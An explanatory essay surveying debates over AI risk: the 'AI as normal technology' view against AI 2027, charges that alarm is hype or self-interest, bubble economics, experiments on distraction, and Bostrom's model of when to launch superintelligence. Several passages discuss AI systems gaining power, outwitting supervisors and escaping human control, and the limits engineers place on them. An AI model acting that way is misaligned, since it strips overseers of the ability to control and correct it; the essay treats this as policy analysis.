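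Narayanan and Kapoor think there are limits on invention too. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. This is probably the weakest of their four points, but they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the other stages would still take decades.

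They also doubt that most of the economy will suddenly become automatable. Once machines do a task cheaply, the price of that task falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do. The set of economically valuable tasks therefore keeps changing, so AGI, if it means doing all of them, keeps getting further away.

### Why they separate intelligence from power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the scale of intelligence that people who fear superintelligence often picture, which runs from mice through humans to machines far above us. They think it is poorly defined and measures the wrong thing. They care about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful because of their knowledge and tools.

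Narayanan and Kapoor therefore focus on keeping AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, though they accept that capabilities will keep growing indefinitely. The fear is that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and eventually have enough to escape human control. People who expect superintelligence mostly assume that nothing can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they rely on alignment to make powerful AI benign. But engineers already know many ways to limit the power of other software. They can give a system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it.

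The plan would fail against an AI that could outwit or persuade any supervisor. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks resemble chess, where computers far outperform people by calculating faster. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think most of the remaining error in such tasks comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

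*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in mid-2025, replied that the best human performance keeps improving. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get, but superforecasters and then teams of superforecasters have since done better. The paper concludes that there is no reason to think the current best is the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limit was never biological, and that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. That is a reasonable way to think about control, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because every improvement in AI also improves the performance of the people it is compared with.

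The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is limited evidence about whether institutions will have time to adapt. A person produced it with AI's help, and checking it, like playing chess, did not require waiting for events in the outside world.

### Policy when experts will not agree

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect research to bring the two camps to agreement soon, and they don't think governments can compromise between them. Letting only a few closely watched companies build powerful AI makes sense if superintelligence is coming. If AI is a normal technology, that policy concentrates power and makes everyone depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one exposes all its users. Computer worms in the 2000s took advantage of a similar dependence on Microsoft Windows. Releasing models openly instead helps competitors and defenders, but one of those models could be impossible to control.

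Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual method of choosing policy under uncertainty, estimating the probability of each future and weighing drawbacks against benefits, when it is applied to AI. Their reason is that forecasters of catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

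"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to settle the odds. The paper argues that governments should therefore treat reducing uncertainty about AI as a goal in its own right. They could, for instance, fund research into how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and consider how much evidence any proposed AI policy would produce.

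The AI Futures Project objects that the distinction fails because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. It also objects that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger were absent. The second objection is stronger, though Narayanan and Kapoor do ask for research and defences. The real dispute is over whether there is time to wait for better measurements. Waiting was sensible for the asteroid because the measurements would arrive years before 2032. If AI research could be automated by 2028, it's much less clear that they would come in time.

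For the meantime their programme is resilience. It has four parts:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building expertise in government, requiring transparency from developers and teaching the public about AI
- setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and helping defenders to use AI
- promoting competition, open models and a variety of regulators.

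Every item except the last should help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that the last could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they would pursue it cautiously, ready to reverse course.

A legal scholar's review in Jotwell takes them to imply that new laws against AGI catastrophe would be premature and directed at the wrong targets. That reading fits their view of licensing but fits the rest of the list less well, because Bengio and colleagues also want several of its measures, for more alarming reasons.

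### Attackers do not have to wait

Even if AI is a normal technology, that is not very reassuring. Thompson (2026) notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that normal technologies have inflated financial bubbles, created monopolies, destroyed jobs, and gone through years of dangerous chaos before regulation caught up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and add that the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and mass urbanisation, and with them the rise of Marxism. They think that if AI is normal, such harms, which come from people using AI for their own ends, matter far more than a machine takeover. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that benchmarks mislead and that diffusion is slow, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than anything before it. The word "normal" tends to hide how large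 a slow change can be.

Thompson, a journalist, finds their account of jobs persuasive but their account of safety much less so. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal needs only the model to attack it. He thinks this may justify giving government extraordinary powers, including the power to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede the point about speed in their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their case on misuse rests instead on the balance between attack and defence. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human can match. Attackers could use them, but defenders gained more, partly because they had better access to their own systems. With biological weapons, an attacker still has to obtain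 materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skill, and governments can make each step harder.

They also doubt that restrictions would achieve much. Nuclear non-proliferation has been enormously costly, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI requires no equivalent material, and openly available models trail the best ones by months. Keeping dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore require ever stricter controls on what companies release and researchers publish. They would rather fund the use of AI to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report such flaws, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

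This answers Thompson only in part. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt to changes in jobs, but it can favour attackers over defenders in cybersecurity, since a small hospital will adopt new tools more slowly than a criminal gang. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger. They expect a rough transition, and recall that teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites in the early days of internet attacks. They accept that restricting access to the tools may help in the short run. A delay of a few months would help considerably if defenders used it to fix their software.

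### From "on track" to dramatic reform

In his 2025 slides, Narayanan wrote of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." By November 2026 he was calling for dramatic reform, in the essay in which Kapoor and colleagues announced a non-profit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They think institutions keep society stable through a turbulent period but must change to keep doing so.

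Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed how they treat recursive self-improvement. They gave it little space in their 2025 essay because they thought that no improvement in an AI's design could remove obstacles outside the AI. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on STABL's research agenda. They remain doubtful, since AI agents still do poorly at open-ended research, but they plan to repeat the test regularly for early warning if they are wrong.

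Kapoor and colleagues explain where they now stand with a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. At the top left are people who think superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. They include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology because they too expect nothing else to restrain it. At the bottom right are people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues put STABL at the top right, the "missing quadrant" of their title, among people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

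Drug development shows how the corners differ. An enthusiast at the top left predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Someone at the bottom right answers that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think that answer is correct but incomplete. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

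Kapoor and colleagues also think society is unprepared, but they worry that hospitals, courts and regulators will neither withstand AI's harms nor capture its benefits, rather than, as Kokotajlo does, that nobody will be able to control the systems companies are building. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that people have made ambitious, concrete plans for building and aligning AI but few for helping society absorb it.

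Having decades to adapt helps only if society uses them, and institutions slow enough to delay AI for that long may also be too slow to reform themselves in that time. The guide cites air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. Resilience requires a legislature to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company with a signature. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US federal government is not known for doing such things well, and suggest that this is why drastic measures look so tempting.

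### Where they part from AI 2027

Two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. When Kokotajlo and his coauthors ask Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025. By their own account, the two sides disagree about how AI comes to cause good or harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does so when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to intervene after a system exists. *AI 2027* argues that what happens inside a few companies could decide the outcome before most people have deployed anything.

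The AI Futures Project therefore considers slow adoption by hospitals irrelevant. It expects the most aggressive users to set the pace, and it focuses on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use their newest models at once. If those models automated research and became superintelligent, they could help their owners overcome bureaucratic obstacles everywhere else.

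The AI Futures Project also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is out of date. A hospital had to buy, install and approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot, and 76% of doctors in one study said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, and argue that having access to a tool, or using it for minor tasks, doesn't count as diffusion. The AI Futures Project seems right that individuals can now adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. But that doesn't show that institutions will reorganise any faster, and most of the gains from electricity came from reorganisation.

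A more fundamental objection is that future AI may learn more efficiently than past AI did. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may only reflect how inefficiently past AI learned from data. If future systems learn as quickly as people do, much of the speed limit on innovation disappears. Some of it would remain, because an AI would still have to spend time in a firm to learn its unwritten habits.

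In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman reduces the normal-technology view to "one prediction and one choice". The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will not give up human supervision for the sake of speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will often reward that choice. Their example is self-driving cars, where cautious Waymo has led, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They give social media as a counterexample, since companies there faced few consequences for neglecting safety because it is so hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm.

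*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two teams agree on. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government, and both think it would be dangerous for AI to improve rapidly in secret. They also expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade. The *AI 2027* team puts its median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

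One of the joint forecasts already looks wrong. Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but Anthropic's models had solved two problems in black hole physics by November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that such breakthroughs should not count against them, because they expect even rapid progress to have slow effects. They concede that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", and that this becomes more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Even without self-improvement, rapid adoption in work where mistakes have serious consequences would be a sign that they are wrong, but they had not yet seen this when they wrote the essay in 2025.

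## The case that the alarm is hype or self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor treat people who expect superintelligence as sincere but mistaken. Harsher critics suspect that the alarm is a kind of advertising. They say that companies oversell the technology, that warnings of catastrophe benefit the people who issue them, and that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

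Any of these accusations could be true while the others are false. When Anthropic announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a group of mathematicians objected in the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI companies use such milestones as "little more than publicity for the superintelligence that they wish to build". But they also called for urgent democratic oversight, because they think the companies' uncontrolled growth threatens society.

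### One name for many technologies

Bender's case that AI is oversold begins with the term "artificial intelligence". She says the scientists who coined it needed a label that would tie together the varied problems they wanted money for and set them apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. The label now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. She argues that these are separate systems, each built for its purpose, and that the shared name makes them look like one thing that can learn anything, so that a success in biology helps to sell a chatbot.

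Chatbots add most to the illusion. People make sense of a sentence by imagining what its author was trying to convey, and they do so by reflex even when there is no author. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so he would not see her conversations with it. Bender accepts that today's language models are far more complex, but she calls their apparent intelligence a "parlor trick" and thinks that, like ELIZA, they only manipulate the form of language.

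The results of 2026 are evidence against part of this argument. Software checked the Riemann proof step by step, so fluent writing that might fool a person could not have got an invalid step past it. The swarm's attack on Hugging Face did not depend on impressing anyone either. De Toffoli and Duede list other AI successes in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*: the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture in May, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, and hundreds of further solutions in October.

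Bender's claim that the systems are all purpose-built is true of a chess program, but it also fits these results badly. Claude holds conversations and writes software as well as proving theorems, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end of the Riemann proof, as McBurnett (2026) recounts in *After the heroes*. In August, before the largest of these results, Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, had objected to people who defend AI by citing discoveries in fields they do not know. They wrote that press coverage usually hides which technology produced the discovery, and they recommend naming it each time. That is good advice, but following it here weakens their objection, because the technology was a large language model, the kind they most distrust.

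The same results are much weaker evidence of how AI performs on work that nobody can check quickly. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that even within the Riemann project, the written version of the proof ran to 250,000 pages, which Alpöge thought were "slop" and did not post. Bender's examples of overselling mostly come from this kind of work. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. Bender argues that if those decisions need judgment, elected officials are avoiding a duty and handing it to a system that will probably reproduce old biases.

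Companies can also exaggerate how much the AI did alone. The Navier–Stokes announcement set off a heated dispute about what human mathematicians had contributed. Bender cites an estimate that about 80% of the effort in building a machine-learning product is work on data, much of it badly paid.

De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection, that a proof should give people understanding and these proofs do not. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This is a serious objection about the purpose of mathematics, but it gives no reason to think AI is less capable than it appears. People worried about control have more reason for concern when a system produces correct results that its owners cannot follow.

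### A bubble around a real technology

People who call AI "hype" often mean that investors are paying too much for it. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* found that "AI hype" has no shared meaning, with some people using it for overvalued start-ups and others for exaggerated claims about the technology. These need separate evidence, because a bubble is about prices rather than what the technology can do.

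The investor Jeremy Grantham (2026) thinks the US stock market has been in a bubble for some time. In *Valuing AI*, he defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend, adjusted for inflation. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that economists in London and Cambridge put the chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026 as high as 97%, though their other methods gave different figures.

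History gives such worries some support. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, looked at about 200 booms that required a large physical build-out, and found that three in four ended in a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. As in the booms that failed, outside money, much of it debt, is paying for AI construction, but unlike them AI already has customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, but that this revenue would have to grow 64% a year to cover the cost of those that companies have committed to build over the next two years.

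A crash would not show that the technology had failed. In the 1840s, British investors expected railways to transform the country and nearly every proposed line to make money. Share prices collapsed and companies abandoned many of the lines, but railways still transformed Britain. Internet shares crashed in 2000, yet the internet went on to change shopping, news and advertising. According to a yearbook of investment returns cited by Cambridge Judge Business School, even someone who bought American technology shares in March 2000, as the crash began, would by now have beaten the US market.

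A delay in expected profits can cause a crash even if nobody changes their mind about the technology. Suppose investors who require a return of 15% a year expect a large profit in two years, then learn it will take ten. The same profit is now worth about a third as much to them, so the share price falls by about two thirds.

Economists at Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Apollo have a similar worry, as Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques (2026) explain in *The AI payoff is real. The timeline is the problem*. Apollo's chief economist found that profit margins were rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Neither economist doubts where AI is heading. A bust could still matter for preparedness, because AI companies need investors' money for ever larger training runs, and transformative AI might come later if that money ran out.

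### What companies gain by sounding the alarm

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their own models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, the Associated Press examined what they stood to gain. Analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Midterm elections were approaching and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a reputation as the industry's cautious leader would help with voters and investors.

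The companies disputed this. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and the share sale would not explain the earlier calls. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

The more specific charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Suppose a law requires a safety audit that costs $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a version of the same story, quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, who thinks the companies are "creating a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. He expects the leaders to look like the safest choice to investors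 and chipmakers, leaving smaller rivals short of money and computing power.

Other critics accuse the same companies of wanting less regulation. They say executives talk about distant catastrophe so that governments will trust the companies to regulate themselves. Both accusations could be right, since a company might want light rules for itself and heavy ones for its rivals. But if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as proof of self-interest, nothing the companies do could count against the charge.

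The charge of regulatory capture is easier to judge one rule at a time. Of the measures that Bengio and colleagues propose, licences to develop advanced AI would suit established companies best, because newcomers would need permission to compete. Liability for foreseeable harm and protection for whistleblowers would mostly burden the companies with the most advanced models and the most staff. The charge is therefore a good reason to exempt small developers, but not to reject safety rules altogether. It hardly applies to MIRI, which wants governments to ban the product these companies hope to sell.

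Some people have given up jobs or risked large sums of money to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, mainly so that he could criticise it freely. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing a promise not to disparage it, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. The engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, shortly before the company's planned share sale, and called for a pause in development. The Associated Press found that the companies then used Coxon's post to advertise their own safety work, so a warning can benefit a company even when the person giving it did not intend that.

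Many others who have raised the alarm never worked for these companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives. Academics can gain attention, grants and book sales from raising the alarm, but they would not gain the protection from competitors that regulation could give AI companies.

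These cases show sincerity, which makes it hard to believe that the alarm is only a sales technique, but sincere people are often wrong. A few resignations are also weak evidence of what most staff believe, because in companies with thousands of employees a handful would probably leave in alarm whether or not the danger was real.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, and pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. She thinks companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, warfare or the environmental impact of data centres. An editorial in *Nature* had made a similar complaint in 2023, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses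 risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

People can care about both existential risk and present harms, but parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff. The charge therefore depends on whether attention to one risk reduces attention to the other. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk raises investment and gives technology executives control of the debate, and the second is that these effects distract from present harms. They find both steps poorly supported. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms.

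The best direct evidence is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

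Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. The threatening headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

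| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
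| Impact if they occur, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-values estimate how often chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them for testing many hypotheses at once. Only one of the seven effects points towards distraction. In Study 2, the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, with a p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to replicate the first two. Study 2 was the only one with British participants, so a difference between countries might explain this, but chance is a simpler explanation. In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

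No independent team appears to have replicated the result. The closest later study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard of a book on AI and extinction. Newcomers to the subject became more worried, but the survey did not ask about present harms, so it cannot show whether concern about extinction distracts people from them.

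Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about AI catastrophe makes ordinary people care less about biased algorithms. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because money and legislative time are limited in a way that concern is not, and because reading five headlines once is unlike years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. A good test would track what a legislature or grant-maker did about present harms after it took up catastrophic ones.

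### Checking a claim when the speaker has a motive

A person's motive for making a claim affects how much their word counts as evidence, but not whether the claim is true. A roofer who says a roof needs replacing stands to make money from the job, but the roof may still leak, so the homeowner should inspect it or ask someone who isn't selling roofs.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's models are dangerous, and the company then warns that they are. If it would have given the same warning about safe models, the reader's estimate should stay at 10%. Many critics go further and treat a self-serving warning as a sign that the danger isn't real, which would make sense only if companies were more likely to warn about safe models than about dangerous ones. If an engineer then resigns in protest, and this is four times as likely when the models are dangerous, the reader's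 estimate should rise to about 31%.

People who dismiss the danger have motives too, although having a motive doesn't make a person's view wrong. The Associated Press reported that AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth and that President Trump, who called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", has struck deals that tie the economy more closely to the success of technology companies. David Sacks, who blames the fear on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist and an adviser to Trump. Bender co-wrote a book called *The AI Con*. On the other side, one of the philosophers who found the distraction argument weak works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

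Some claims can be settled without weighing anyone's motives. In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, Singal (2026) describes how many people spread a supposed debunking of the proof after the Riemann announcement. Anthropic had an interest in the proof being right, and some of its critics would have been glad to see it fail. But Alpöge had published the code, so anyone who doubted the proof could run the checker.

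## The case against acting early, and how to weigh it

Even if the people raising the alarm are sincere and their forecasts are sound, governments might do better to wait. Early action has drawbacks too, and they are easy to overlook because people who would have gained from an abandoned invention never find out what they lost.

### Rules for a technology nobody has seen

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the general case against acting early in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He thinks people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies, and that governments should intervene in advance only when someone makes a compelling case that a technology will cause serious harm. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Ten Ways the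 Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They want policymakers to assume that most uses of AI will do more good than harm, and to deal with particular problems as they arise.

Early rules can go wrong because lawmakers have to guess what the technology will be like. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines, but the requirement also held back light motor cars until a new Act exempted them in 1896.

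Something similar has already happened with AI. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since made large gains by letting models use more computing power when answering, and training thresholds do not count that additional computing power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this may make such thresholds less effective.

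Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic misuse. He argued that the bill would effectively outlaw new open models, because a developer who lets anyone modify a model cannot promise what people will do with it.

These examples count most against rules that lock in technical details or require guarantees developers can't give. A law that requires companies to report what they already know about their models depends much less on predicting how the models will develop.

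### What restraint might set off

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that several heads of AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and that others objected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the leading companies to coordinate with help from democratic governments, and those governments to work with authoritarian ones, though he admitted that China's cooperation would be hard to get. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported "pacing", meaning progress that is rapid but slower than it could be. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and some technology leaders resented the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

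Many opponents of a slowdown expect China to ignore it. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies did not, the world might get the same technology at about the same time, from developers Washington trusts less. This is a strong argument against measures that would lose a country much of its lead, but some safety measures delay companies very little. For example, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed.

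In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Officials would need strong powers to stop people from training AI, and might use them for other ends. If the pause exempted national security, AI development would move from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight and more attention to destructive uses. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended.

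Warnings can also damage credibility. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Someone who warns of a 10% chance of disaster should expect no disaster nine times out of ten, but the public may count each of those nine as a false alarm. Bostrom worries that pausing too early would look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later pause. He also allows that a failed campaign could do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

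### What a delay would cost in lives

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger of AI widely known, but his 2026 paper is mostly about the danger of waiting to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them, including ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die.

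His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

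$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

He then lets people choose when to launch. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die during it who could have been saved. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m₁* the rate after a successful one (1/1400). Let *p₀* be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best time to wait is

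$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these waits:

| Chance of catastrophe if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
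| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Most of the waits are short, because a couple of years is enough if safety work is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow, unless the danger is extreme. But the risk at launch can still be large. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when it reaches 19%. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by only about two percentage points, while about 2% of people would die that year who would have lived if the launch had gone ahead and succeeded.

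For policy, the most important of Bostrom's refinements is about when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then delay deployment for months or a few years.

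Bostrom's model counts only the lives of people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from living, whereas a delay of a few decades would harm those generations very little, so someone who cares about them should accept much longer waits. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he explained that he had meant to analyse that view too but left it out because the text was already long. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". Under Bostrom's model, older people generally have more reason to hurry than younger ones, but Häggström, who is 58, fears that the race will kill him before he reaches 65.

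A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison in favour of speed and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy. His late pause would also need much early preparation, because someone would need the ability to test the system and the authority to hold it back. In his model of testing, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes any one test 80% of the time. Better tests would make his plan much safer, and researchers can start developing them now.

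### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and when governments set out to remove it half a century later, refineries and car engines had been built around it.

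The Collingridge dilemma gives both sides an argument. People who favour waiting can say that nobody yet knows what AI will do, and people who favour acting can say that society will soon depend on it too much to change course. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the case for a strong measure can weaken as the evidence for it improves. Its example is closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how far the disease will spread.

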